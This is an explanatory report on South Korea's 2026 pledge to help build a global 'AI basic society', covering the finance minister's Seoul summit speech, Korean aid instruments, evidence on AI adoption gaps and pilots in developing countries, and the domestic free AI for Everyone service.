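# South Korea's pledge to help build a global "AI basic society"

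## What the finance minister pledged in October 2026

"AI basic society" is the South Korean government's name for a society in which everyone can use artificial intelligence as a basic right. The phrase comes from domestic policy, but the government also applies it to the world. On 20 October 2026 the finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, told an international summit in Seoul that his government was working towards a "global AI basic society", in which no country or person goes without the benefits of AI. South Korea would contribute largely as an aid donor. It wants to host the AI centres of several development banks, has paid into a World Bank fund, and intends to find AI projects in poorer countries that Korean aid can support.

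Lee was speaking at the World Bank's Global AI and Digital Summit. The World Bank is a multilateral development bank, which means it is owned by many governments and lends to and advises developing countries. Other such banks, including the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, each focus on one region.

### The words of the pledge

The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026), the English account of the speech, comes from the news agency Yonhap. It opens with the statement that South Korea "will help build" such a society. That wording is Yonhap's, and Lee promises less in the sentences it quotes. He said that his country wanted to be a partner to developing countries in their "AI transformations". An AI transformation is the adoption of AI across a country's economy and public services.

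서 (2026), in *이형일 "韓 경험·역량 바탕 개도국 AI 전환 파트너 될 것"*, quotes him at greater length in Korean. Lee said the government is pursuing a Global AI Hub to bring about the global AI basic society. The hub would bring the AI cooperation centres of six development banks together in South Korea. Neither account quotes a separate promise to build the society. Read strictly, he committed his government to pursuing the hub and to being a partner, and cited the society as a very large aim that justified the hub. "Pledge" is still a fair word because the aim is official policy, but the headline suggests a firmer commitment than Lee made in the speech.

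The two accounts also differ on the banks' role. In the English account, South Korea is "working with" the six banks to set up the hub. In the Korean quotation, only the government is pursuing it, and Lee does not say how far the banks have committed themselves.

The phrase "global AI basic society" was already in use before the pledge. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, dates it to 8 September 2025, when the government's new AI strategy committee made "contributing to a global AI basic society" one of three pillars of AI policy. The other two were a stronger domestic AI industry and the spread of AI nationwide. President Lee Jae Myung took the idea to the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, in June 2026. Asia Economy's *President Lee Attends G7, Calls for All Nations to Share AI Benefits* reports his argument that a gap in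 technology must not become a gap in growth.

Finance minister Lee had been in the post for exactly four weeks when he gave the speech. The president nominated him on 30 August 2026 (Park, 2026, *Lee nominates 6 ministers in Cabinet reshuffle*) and approved his appointment on 22 September (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee approves appointments of finance, defense, land minister nominees*). Most of what Lee presented was the work of his predecessor, Koo Yun-cheol, who took office on 19 July 2025 (Asia Economy, *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yooncheol Holds First Executive Meeting*). The World Bank centre that Lee praised opened during Koo's term. In April 2026, while in Washington for a G20 meeting, Koo also secured a memorandum for an Inter-American Development Bank AI hub in South Korea, to open in 2027 (Asia Economy, 2026, *Proposing G20-Level Cooperation for Supply Chain Stability and Economic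 Recovery*).

The handover probably changed little, because Lee inherited a programme that his own ministry had been running. He is a career official who entered public service in 1993, and The Investor notes that he was first vice minister in the same ministry when the president chose him.

### The summit in Seoul

The World Bank launched the summit in 2024 and holds it every year. The first was called the Global Digital Summit, with no mention of AI. The 2026 meeting was the first outside Washington and drew about 900 people from some 160 countries, which the finance ministry described as a record. Attendees included ministers responsible for digital policy and people from private companies. Attendance was by invitation, but the bank streamed some sessions.

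The World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit 2026* (2026) lists South Korea's finance and science ministries together as the Bank's partners. Two press reports each name the World Bank and only one of the ministries as hosts. The Korea Herald names the science ministry, and 김 (2026), in *세계은행 AI·디지털 서밋 첫 서울 개최…160개국 900명 집결*, names the finance ministry.

The dates vary for a similar reason. The bank's event notice, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global AI and Digital Summit 2026*, lists the event for 19 to 22 October. The science ministry held sessions at the Grand Hyatt hotel on the 19th, with ministers or vice ministers from about 60 countries, according to 이데일리's *[포토] 과기정통부-세계은행, ‘글로벌 AI·디지털 서밋’ 개최* (2026). Lee spoke at the same hotel on the 20th, which the finance ministry treats as the opening.

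Jobs were the main theme. The bank expects 1.2 billion young people to enter the workforce of developing countries over the next 10 to 15 years, and it asked the summit how AI could help to employ them. Much of the programme dealt with what must be in place before AI is useful, such as affordable internet connections and devices, digital skills, and identity and payment systems. The bank also promoted what it calls "small AI", meaning tools that meet a local need, work in local languages and run on poor connections. An advice service that farmers can use on a cheap phone would be an example.

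### The means Lee named

Besides the hub, Lee pointed to three instruments, which 서 reports but the English account omits. The first is the World Bank's AI and digital knowledge centre in Seoul, which opened in December 2025 and which Lee said was playing a leading role. The second is a World Bank fund for AI and digital projects, which the South Korean government financed. It helps developing countries adopt AI tools and prepare particular sectors for them. The third is the government's "K-AI package", which combines AI software with data centres, power or other infrastructure. Lee said the government would use it to find projects that suit developing countries' needs and conditions.

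Lee described the centre and the fund as already operating. He said the government was pursuing the hub, and he announced a search for projects for the K-AI package. He tied all these efforts to a World Bank target of giving a billion people digital access and opportunities by 2030, and said South Korea was contributing to it.

Official development assistance (ODA) is aid that governments give to promote the economic development and welfare of developing countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets the rules for what its members may count as ODA. It can be a grant, which the recipient keeps, or a concessional loan, which the recipient must repay, but at lower interest and over a longer period than the market offers.

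When a donor makes a concessional loan, the OECD's rules let it count as aid only the amount lent minus what the future repayments are worth today. Suppose a donor lends $100 million without interest to one of the poorest countries, which repays it in a single sum after ten years. The OECD discounts payments from such countries at 9% a year, so the repayment has a present value of 100 ÷ 1.09¹⁰, or about $42 million. The donor reports the other $58 million as ODA, although the borrower still owes the full $100 million.

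South Korea makes such loans through its Economic Development Cooperation Fund (EDCF), which the Export-Import Bank of Korea runs for the finance ministry. EDCF loans are the main source of finance for the K-AI package, which is why a finance minister made the offer rather than a science or foreign minister. It also means that developing countries would have to repay part of the help Lee described.

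Aid is "tied" when the recipient must spend it on goods or services from the donor country. A tied loan for an AI system helps the borrower buy the system and gives the order to a company in the donor country, but the borrower can't choose a better or cheaper supplier elsewhere. The "partner" in Lee's speech could therefore be both lender and seller, to an extent that depends on the terms of each loan.

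By contrast, the World Bank's fund is a trust fund, in which a donor places money with an international body to spend on purposes they have agreed. South Korea has long experience with such funds. Son, in *Ministry of Economy and Finance-WB Hold 'Innovation and Digital Forum'*, describes a Korean fund at the World Bank that dates from October 2012. The bank administers the money, so the donor gives up some control but gains access to the bank's staff and its contacts with governments.

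Governments often begin larger plans, such as a hub for several banks, with a letter of intent, a signed statement that the parties mean to cooperate. It is usually not binding. A memorandum of understanding, like the one for the Inter-American Development Bank's hub, commonly serves the same purpose.

Judged by these terms, the speech lacked specifics. In both accounts, Lee names no sum of money for the global AI basic society or any of the four instruments, gives no opening date for the hub, accepts no legal duty towards any country, and offers no test of success. "No country and no person" is a demanding standard, but a government could claim to meet it when everyone lives within reach of a network, when everyone can open a free chatbot, or only when people benefit from using one. The only number and deadline in the speech, a billion people by 2030, belong to the World Bank, and Lee did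 not put a figure on South Korea's share.

The speech alone gives outsiders almost nothing to hold the government to. This is not unusual for an opening speech, and ministers seldom announce budgets at other people's conferences. Any specific commitments have to come from the separate agreements and projects behind the speech.

### The meeting with Ajay Banga

The day before the speech, Finance Minister Lee received the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, at the government complex in Seoul. Banga had also met that morning with President Lee, who told him he hoped for deeper global cooperation on AI, according to *李대통령 "글로벌 AI 협력 심화 기대"…세계은행 총재 "산업 발전 논의"* (박, 2026).

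The minister and Banga agreed in general terms to make active use of South Korea's AI skills and experience in their work with developing countries, 서 reports, and noted that two recent World Bank publications had drawn attention to both.

They also discussed how South Korea, which builds nuclear reactors at home and has exported them, could use that experience to give developing countries a steady supply of electricity. The World Bank is returning to nuclear finance after decades away. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told lawmakers that Banga has made it a priority (IANS, *Ajay Banga makes nuclear energy World Bank priority*, 2026). The two men only discussed the idea, and neither account of their meeting mentions a project or a country.

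Banga himself seems to have been more interested in private money. He praised South Korea for having public funds, private capital and technology, and said he wanted to greatly expand the bank's cooperation with Korean companies that invest in developing countries. The two also agreed that industrial growth should lead to jobs and opportunities for young people. The conversation was at least as much about Korean business abroad as about access to AI, so the language of the speech alone gives an incomplete picture.

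Lee also asked Banga to support promoting more Koreans to senior posts at the bank. Eighteen days later, on 6 November, the finance ministry announced that Um Woo-chong, a former managing director general of the Asian Development Bank, would become a vice president of the World Bank Group. 박 (2026), in *세계은행 부총재에 엄우종 전 ADB사무총장…두 번째 한국인 선임*, calls him the second Korean at that rank. The first, Kim Sang-bu, has been vice president for digital matters and AI since July 2024.

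The meeting probably did not lead to Um's appointment. He will head a new body that settles disputes over the bank's projects and checks whether they followed the bank's rules. Because the body has to be independent of the bank's management, the board, rather than Banga, fills the post.

### From recipient to donor

Lee based his offer on South Korea's own history. He said the country had grown from a recipient of aid into a donor, and had learned along the way how technology can change an economy and people's lives.

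The dates support the first part. South Korea joined the World Bank in 1955, two years after the end of the Korean War. In *Keynote address by Anna Bjerde, World Bank Managing Director of Operations*, Bjerde (2025) recalled that it was then one of the poorest economies in the world, with more than 60 percent of its people living in extreme poverty. In 1987, while still a borrower itself, it set up the EDCF and began to lend to other developing countries. It joined the OECD in 1996 and the OECD's committee of aid donors in 2010. According to the World Bank's *A Decade of Innovation*, the bank opened an office in South Korea in 2013 with Korean support. The AI and digital centre followed on 1 December 2025. In announcing it, 기획재정부 (2025), the finance ministry under its former name, presented the bank's choice of South Korea as recognition of the country's strength in digital technology and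 AI.

Few donors have a history like South Korea's, and it gives Lee some standing with governments tired of advice from countries that have been rich for a century. Korean officials also have experience running ministries on borrowed money.

The story is much weaker as evidence for AI. South Korea joined the OECD before most of its households had the internet. It got there partly by learning to make steel, ships, cars and electronics and sell them abroad. A country that borrows to pay for a foreign AI system is in a different position, unless it also learns to build or adapt such systems. Technology was not the only cause, either. The World Bank, in its notice for the Seoul summit, attributes South Korea's digital economy to "sustained investment, innovation, and public policy", and a donor can supply only part of that.

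## How far poorer countries lag in AI, and what access alone achieves

Most of the world is a long way from the society Lee described. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.2 percent of working-age people in the Global South, roughly the world's poorer countries, used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In the Global North, roughly the richer countries, the share was 28.8 percent. These are Microsoft's figures, taken from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

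Microsoft estimates these shares from telemetry, the anonymous usage data that its products send back. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) counts people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period. According to its report on the second half of 2025 (Microsoft, 2026), the company then adjusts the data for each country's population, internet use and mix of devices and operating systems. Phones rarely run Microsoft's operating system, so the estimate probably depends more on the adjustment and less on the data in countries where people go online mainly by phone. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. The latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

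| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed. Use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the whole period, and slightly faster in the South in the latest quarter. When both groups grow at the same rate, the gap in points keeps widening until the richer group runs short of new users. The table is therefore good evidence that the South isn't catching up, but weaker evidence that it is falling ever further behind. The change from half-years to quarters in 2026 also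 makes the rows slightly less comparable.

South Korea is on the leading side of this gap and is quickly pulling further ahead. Its share rose 3.5 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 37.1 to 40.6 percent. That was the largest percentage-point rise of any economy, and more than the Global South gained over the whole period in the table. InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency reporting the same data, puts South Korea 12th in the world. Thailand, one of the better-connected developing countries, stood at 13.4 percent.

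The poorest countries use AI much less than the averages suggest. By April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries had, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Among middle-income countries, the share was 5.8 percent in the upper group and 4.7 percent in the lower one. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and they cover only one product. For example, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure but does not explain the low-income one.

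The 0.7 percent figure is a share of internet users, so the share of all people in the poorest countries who use ChatGPT is even lower. About 32 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 93 percent in high-income countries. Multiplying the two shares gives roughly 2 ChatGPT users per 1,000 people in low-income countries and 230 per 1,000 in high-income countries. The calculation mixes data from 2025 and 2026, so it is only a rough guide, but the difference is about a hundredfold and would remain large even if the estimates were well off.

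The gap in AI use looks much smaller among businesses. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States in 2026. About a fifth of small firms in the six developing countries had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed and nearly 90 percent work in businesses with fewer than ten people. The survey therefore provides little evidence about AI use where most people in those countries work.

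### What people lack besides the software

The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated in November that 6.3 billion people were online and 2 billion were not (ITU, 2026). It combines data on use, subscriptions, prices and network coverage, and revises its estimates for earlier years as better data arrive.

At least 1.7 billion of those 2 billion people have mobile coverage but don't use the internet. ITU estimates that 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, which leaves only about 250 million people outside it. One reason people with coverage stay offline is price. In the least developed countries, a UN-recognised group of the poorest states, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average income, compared with the usual target of 2 percent. Another reason is that only 57 percent of people aged ten and over in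 low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

People in low-income countries who do get online have less data and less access to fast networks. The average mobile broadband subscription there carries 3.4 gigabytes of data a month, about a sixth of the amount in a high-income country. 5G networks reach 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones. A text chatbot needs little data, but voice, images and video need much more.

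Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) reports that nearly four billion people "lack the basics needed to participate in the AI economy". That is about twice ITU's count, presumably because taking part requires more than an internet connection.

Electricity is one of those basics. The World Bank reports that in 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity supply and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. These figures matter directly for any plan to teach children with AI, though they don't cover homes or clinics. Through their Mission 300 programme, the Bank and its partners aim to bring energy to 300 million people in the region by 2030.

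The gap in computing power is even wider, though it is easier to measure in money than in machines. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. That is more than Argentina's entire economy produced in 2025, which was $681 billion. The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI companies, chosen by value and place in the supply chain. Two are Chinese, and the other 15 have their headquarters in rich economies. Two of those 15, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean and make memory chips.

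Developing countries earn some of this spending because they supply about half of global exports of the goods that go into AI systems, chiefly from China, Mexico and Malaysia. These exports benefit countries with electronics factories, but not most low-income countries.

The effect of language is harder to measure. A few languages dominate the text that developers use to train AI models, and governments in poorer countries name weak support for local languages as one of the main obstacles to using AI in public services. Better language support seems to raise use. AI use in Japan rose from 22.5 to 24.7 percent in a quarter, the fastest proportional growth in Microsoft's latest figures, and Microsoft had already linked growth there to models' improvement in languages other than English. But Japan is rich and well connected, so language was one of the few barriers left. A farmer who speaks a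 language with little text online usually faces several others.

The World Bank asked 57 governments what prevented them from using AI. For public-facing services, those in poorer countries cited poor connections and a lack of skills among both citizens and staff. In back offices, the main complaint was about data. Many governments' records are scattered across PDF manuals, legal documents and old computer systems, and some information is known only to staff. The survey recorded officials' opinions, so it shows where they feel the shortage more than how large it is. Job advertisements are a firmer measure. In the first half of 2025, the share of online postings that mentioned AI skills was more than five times higher in high-income than in middle-income countries.

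Many children also lack the more basic skill of reading. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so a chatbot that answers in writing is of little use to them, even in their own language.

Kim (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis in *Bridging Gaps in Global AI Adoption*, a brief for the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy. Kim calls better digital infrastructure the urgent priority for low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and skills another key consideration. The brief also reports that countries' readiness for AI correlates closely with their progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover areas such as schooling, health and energy. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, but it suggests that the countries least ready for AI also lag in many of these areas.

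### What the World Bank expects

The World Bank published its World Development Report on 4 August 2026. The report's main claim is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline".

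The argument starts from poor countries' shortage of doctors, teachers, farm advisers and capable officials. Training more takes a generation. Unlike steam engines and power lines, AI can do some of the thinking these people do. It could also let a nurse screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a specialist. If so, AI is most valuable in countries with the fewest experts.

Whether a country gets that benefit depends on what the World Bank calls complements, the things AI needs in order to work, such as power, internet access, skills, local data and competent institutions. The Bank advises countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later, if ever, build leading models of their own. It says on the page presenting the study that "importing AI tools is also not enough," and it expects the largest gains to come from adapting them.

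The Bank is less worried than many about jobs in poor countries. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones. These estimates are based on the tasks in each job, so they show what AI could do, not what employers will choose. About four in five jobs in developing countries fall into neither group, and many of these are manual jobs that generative AI does little to protect or help.

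Countries such as India and the Philippines, which built large industries on call centres and office work for foreign clients, could still lose a great deal. One big freelance platform reported that outsourcing to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. That is one company's experience, and other studies find no effect, or even more outsourcing because workers produce more.

The World Bank's *East Asia and Pacific Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) covers developing economies in South Korea's region. It finds that AI is lifting growth in those that make AI-related goods, while its effect on the rest of the economy is "less apparent". AI use is growing among people and firms in the region's developing economies but remains lower than in advanced economies. The comparison for individuals uses Microsoft's data, so it does not independently confirm Microsoft's findings. For most of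 these countries, the Bank recommends closer regional cooperation and the kind of small AI tools it promoted at the Seoul summit.

The Bank presents South Korea in that report as a source of technology. It writes that AI innovation in East Asia is "pivoting from Japan to China and the Republic of Korea", in both adapting existing systems and building new ones. This supports Lee's claim that his country has something to offer. But a country that is good at inventing AI isn't necessarily good at helping others use it, and the Bank says poorer countries mostly need help using it.

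### What happened when people got the tools

A test in Kenya suggests that whether people benefit from access to a good AI tool depends on their starting point. Small business owners there received advice from an AI assistant on WhatsApp about managing stock, answering customers and writing advertisements. The World Bank reports that only the businesses already doing well benefited. Their owners were better at choosing which advice to take and at carrying it out.

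The result suggests that access alone does not ensure benefit, because the owners had the same tool, in an app that many small firms already use. Their outcomes differed because of judgement and perhaps money, since some advice is expensive to follow. The result also differs from studies of customer support, professional writing and programming, in which AI helped less experienced workers perform more advanced tasks. This is probably because an employee has a defined task and a manager who checks the work, while a shopkeeper has to decide alone which of many plausible suggestions suits the shop.

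Results in education are more hopeful. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. They had two half-hour sessions a week for eight months, or about 35 hours. According to a 2024 evaluation that the World Bank cites, they gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars per pupil. Few school programmes achieve as much at such a low cost. The World Bank also finds that AI tutoring has produced meaningful gains in several other countries.

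Rori differed from the Kenyan assistant in ways that probably mattered. The pupils had a fixed timetable and a subject with right answers, and they didn't have to work out what to do with the advice. The designers had also chosen a phone and a network that the children could use. The tutor still would not help a child who has not learned to read.

Something similar seems to hold for teachers. In Sierra Leone, teachers increasingly used an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of a web search, because it was cheaper and gave more useful help in matching lessons to pupils' levels. Early evidence shows that teachers were more likely to use such tools when somebody had shown them how to fit the tools into their work. This evidence covers use but not what the pupils learned.

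In health, the best-designed study in the Bank's overview is a randomised trial of PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers, covering 40 health facilities in Kenya. Mothers with access to it learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. These are steps towards better health, but the Bank does not report whether mothers or babies were healthier. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging let clinics screen nearly 40 percent more patients a day for an eye complication of diabetes. Whether this saved anyone's sight depends on what happened after the screening.

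Other results concern only the software's accuracy. In a 2020 study, Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural officers. A correct diagnosis helps a farmer only if a treatment exists and the farmer can afford it. Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Telangana, where AI weather forecasts changed what farmers did. Some raised their spending by as much as a third and others made net savings of up to $560, though the typical farmer presumably saw smaller changes.

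Several tools also performed poorly in new settings. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics did not match its training data. In Nigeria, a tool that advised on medical decisions recommended far too many laboratory tests because it reflected medical practice in rich countries. A patient there might pay for tests that a local doctor would not have ordered. In Bangladesh, researchers used AI and mobile phone records to find poor households for cash payments, but the system was less accurate than traditional methods.

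This evidence is weak support for a global programme. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, and the World Bank concludes that few AI health tools have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. It also acknowledges that definitive evidence that AI brings faster growth, better jobs or better services at scale is hard to find.

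The evidence is also ageing, since the evaluations of Rori and PROMPTS date from 2024 and models have become far more capable since then. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in the Nigerian clinic, and it might help the weaker Kenyan businesses by asking better questions before it gives advice. But it can't fix a clinic's lighting or pay for a shopkeeper's new stock. So the older trials may well understate what AI can now do for people who have the other resources they need, but still be a fair guide to what happens to people who lack them.

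### Catching up or falling further behind

History partly supports the expectation that cheap access will close the gap. Lower-income countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. AI took months to spread. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half. Many firms now give away models that anyone can download and adapt, and the price of using the leading commercial ones has fallen sharply, so a country can get much of the benefit of research that cost others hundreds of billions of dollars.

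The traffic figures are less impressive per person. In 2025, developing countries had more than half of the users of four leading chatbots, but they also had 6.8 billion people, about four in five of the world's population. The speed at which a technology arrives is also a poor guide to how deeply it is used. It can reach a country's capital within months but take decades to reach its villages, as electricity did.

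The opposing view is that AI benefits those who already have skills, infrastructure or ownership of the models. The Kenyan businesses fit this pattern, as do firms in China, where the largest gains from AI went to already highly productive companies in regions with good digital networks and financial systems. The companies that control the models, chips and data centres can also raise prices or withdraw a service, and their governments can restrict exports. Even free models may become scarcer. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that developers release openly has been falling since 2020.

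The Bank's growth estimates show how both views can be partly right. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies. Developing countries grow faster than they would have without AI, and still faster than advanced economies, but their lead shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At these rates, developing economies would take about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, compared with about 25 years without AI.

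Those estimates are scenarios, and they depend heavily on how fast each group adopts AI. In the Bank's analysis of productivity, about two-thirds of the difference between the two groups comes from slower adoption in developing countries. The rest presumably reflects the kinds of work people do. This is the strongest argument for programmes like South Korea's, because aid can affect adoption much more than it can change how many people work as farmers or accountants.

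The evidence so far suggests that poor countries can gain a great deal from AI, as the pupils in Ghana did, and still fall further behind because rich countries gain more. A promise that nobody will go without the benefits of AI is therefore easier to keep than a promise to narrow the gap between countries. A government that makes the first promise should not get credit for the second.

### What a programme must do to narrow the gap

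To narrow the gap, a programme has to reach people who would not otherwise have used AI. In the poorest countries that often means paying for electricity, phones and data before paying for software. It can also mean designing for the devices people own, such as a voice service on a basic phone for those who can't read. One strength of South Korea's K-AI packages is that they can include power and other infrastructure, but a new power supply for a data centre in the capital does not bring electricity to a rural school.

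The tools need local data and a local test before anyone relies on them. The failures in Nigeria and Viet Nam were predictable, because both systems were trained on data from patients elsewhere. Testing is a small burden compared with the harm of wrong treatment, but it requires people in the country who can interpret the results and have the authority to stop a launch. Governments also need someone to keep testing after launch, because a model becomes less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data.

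Training has to cover more than how to open the app. The weaker businesses in Kenya needed help choosing and applying advice, and the teachers in Sierra Leone used AI more once they had guidance. That support takes time and staff, so donors may be tempted to cut it. They should also report results separately for those who started out behind, because the average can improve even when all the gains go to those who were already ahead.

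The country must be able to keep the system running and to switch to another one. A pilot that ends when its grant runs out leaves little behind, and a system that only one foreign company can repair gives that company leverage in every later negotiation. The World Bank suggests combining open models with computing centres shared by several countries in a region, which costs far less than building everything at home. Tied loans, which must be spent on suppliers from the lending country, tend to make borrowers more dependent on those suppliers.

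Finally, somebody has to measure the tool's effect on people's lives, preferably against a comparable group without it. The Kenyan business assistant would have looked like a success if judged by the number of accounts, training places or data centres. Few countries can insist on better evidence. More than 80 had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. The other 24 will mostly be choosing from what donors and vendors offer them.

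## AI as a basic right inside South Korea

The AI basic society began as a promise to South Koreans. The science ministry runs its main domestic programme, AI for Everyone, under which three groups of companies are due to launch AI services for the whole population on 15 December 2026. The government has presented the programme as free since July, but two weeks before the planned launch, President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet that he would rather people paid something.

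### From basic income to AI basic society

President Lee became known for promoting basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of income or employment. As governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, he tried a small version that, from 2019, paid 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter in "local currency", a voucher for local shops. In a speech to parliament in September 2022, he set out a broader idea, the "basic society", in which the state guarantees everyone a decent minimum in areas such as income, housing, health care and education. Cash is only one way to do this, so a government can claim to be building a basic society without paying a basic income.

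An AI basic society could guarantee access to AI itself, as the state does with schooling, or use AI to provide the older basics. Lee leaned towards the second meaning in his San Francisco declaration in July 2026, which proposed using AI to strengthen access to education and health care, according to Daum's *Lee’s San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub*. His ministers and advisers talk more about access to AI itself. Giving everyone a free chatbot would meet that goal, but it would not by itself improve access to health care.

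Officials were using the phrase by September 2025, three months after Lee became president, and may well have used it earlier. The national AI action plan dates the global version to September 8. On September 23, Lee told the UN General Assembly that "AI for All" would become the international community's "new normal", according to asiae.co.kr's *President Lee*. The next day, in *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, he described "the basic AI society" as something South Korea was working towards.

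At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in the Korean city of Gyeongju on 1 November 2025, Lee said South Korea "will realize" a global AI basic society in which all of humanity benefits equally, 파이낸셜뉴스's *President Lee* (2025) reports. This went well beyond the finance minister's statement a year later that nobody should go without the benefits. Equal benefit would require the gap between countries to close, which no single donor could bring about. Lee presented the idea to the world eight months before his government announced the programme meant to show it working at home.

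### How AI access became a "basic right"

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, wrote on social media on 2 July 2026 that infrastructure alone does not make a country an AI power, and that South Korea had to work out how to build an AI basic society whose benefits everyone shares (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안*, quotes the post). Eleven days later he announced AI for Everyone at a government meeting on budget strategy. 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*, reports his view that everyone should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic.

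On 21 July, Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, wrote on Facebook that "access to AI should now be regarded as a basic right," according to *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026). Kim reasoned that AI will increasingly determine people's opportunities, so the state has a duty to see that nobody is shut out.

He also distinguished the policy, which would guarantee each citizen a minimum of computing, from cash welfare, saying that "if cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce." This contrast is too simple, because cash can also pay for an AI subscription, or for a course or tool that the recipient needs more. Computing helps people produce only if they have work it can improve and know how to use it, which is where the weaker Kenyan businesses struggled.

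In June 2026, 파이낸셜뉴스 reported the president's view that returning part of AI's excess profits to the public would need a new mechanism such as a basic income. This could coexist with free AI. Free AI helps people who can use it, but a basic income would also help those who lose work to AI.

### What AI for Everyone provides

The programme promises a free general chatbot with no cap on use. It also promises agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as applying for a benefit. Bahk reports that the companies must keep the essential functions free even after they have used up the computing that the government gives them, but may charge for premium features and specialised services. From 2027 the government wants to add personal assistants that help with money, learning and retirement planning.

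Kim (2026) writes in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that no other country has attempted anything close. The 51 million are roughly the whole population, but officials usually say "citizens", which leaves it unclear whether foreign residents are included.

Many of those people already use AI. A survey for 2025 found that about 23 million people in South Korea used generative AI, and the science ministry says 21 million of them rely on free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Those versions limit daily use, so the ministry worries about a growing divide between people who pay and people who don't, as 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는* explains. The programme offers the 21 million more use and perhaps a better model. It could make a bigger difference to the more than 25 million who were not using AI, though some of them are small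 children.

Six groups applied to run the service, and on 28 August the ministry chose those led by SK Telecom and KT, both telecom companies, and Kakao, which owns the country's main messaging app. In the final presentations, accessibility and plans for winning users were worth 50 of the 100 points. Quality, stability and security together were worth 30, and the contribution to South Korea's AI industry was worth 20. This weighting favoured companies that already had tens of millions of customers. It also made sense for a programme about access, although a plan for winning users can score well by attracting people who already use ChatGPT.

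The three services will share the AI for Everyone brand but keep their own names. *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) lists the names, and *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) covers the models.

| Lead company | Service | Main ways to use it | Korean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.Dot All (에이닷올) | Phone calls, text messages, an app | A.X K2, Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 |
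| KT | Ieum Cube (이음큐브) | An app, the Daum web portal, television | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 |
| Kakao | Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사) | The KakaoTalk messaging app | Kanana, EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 |

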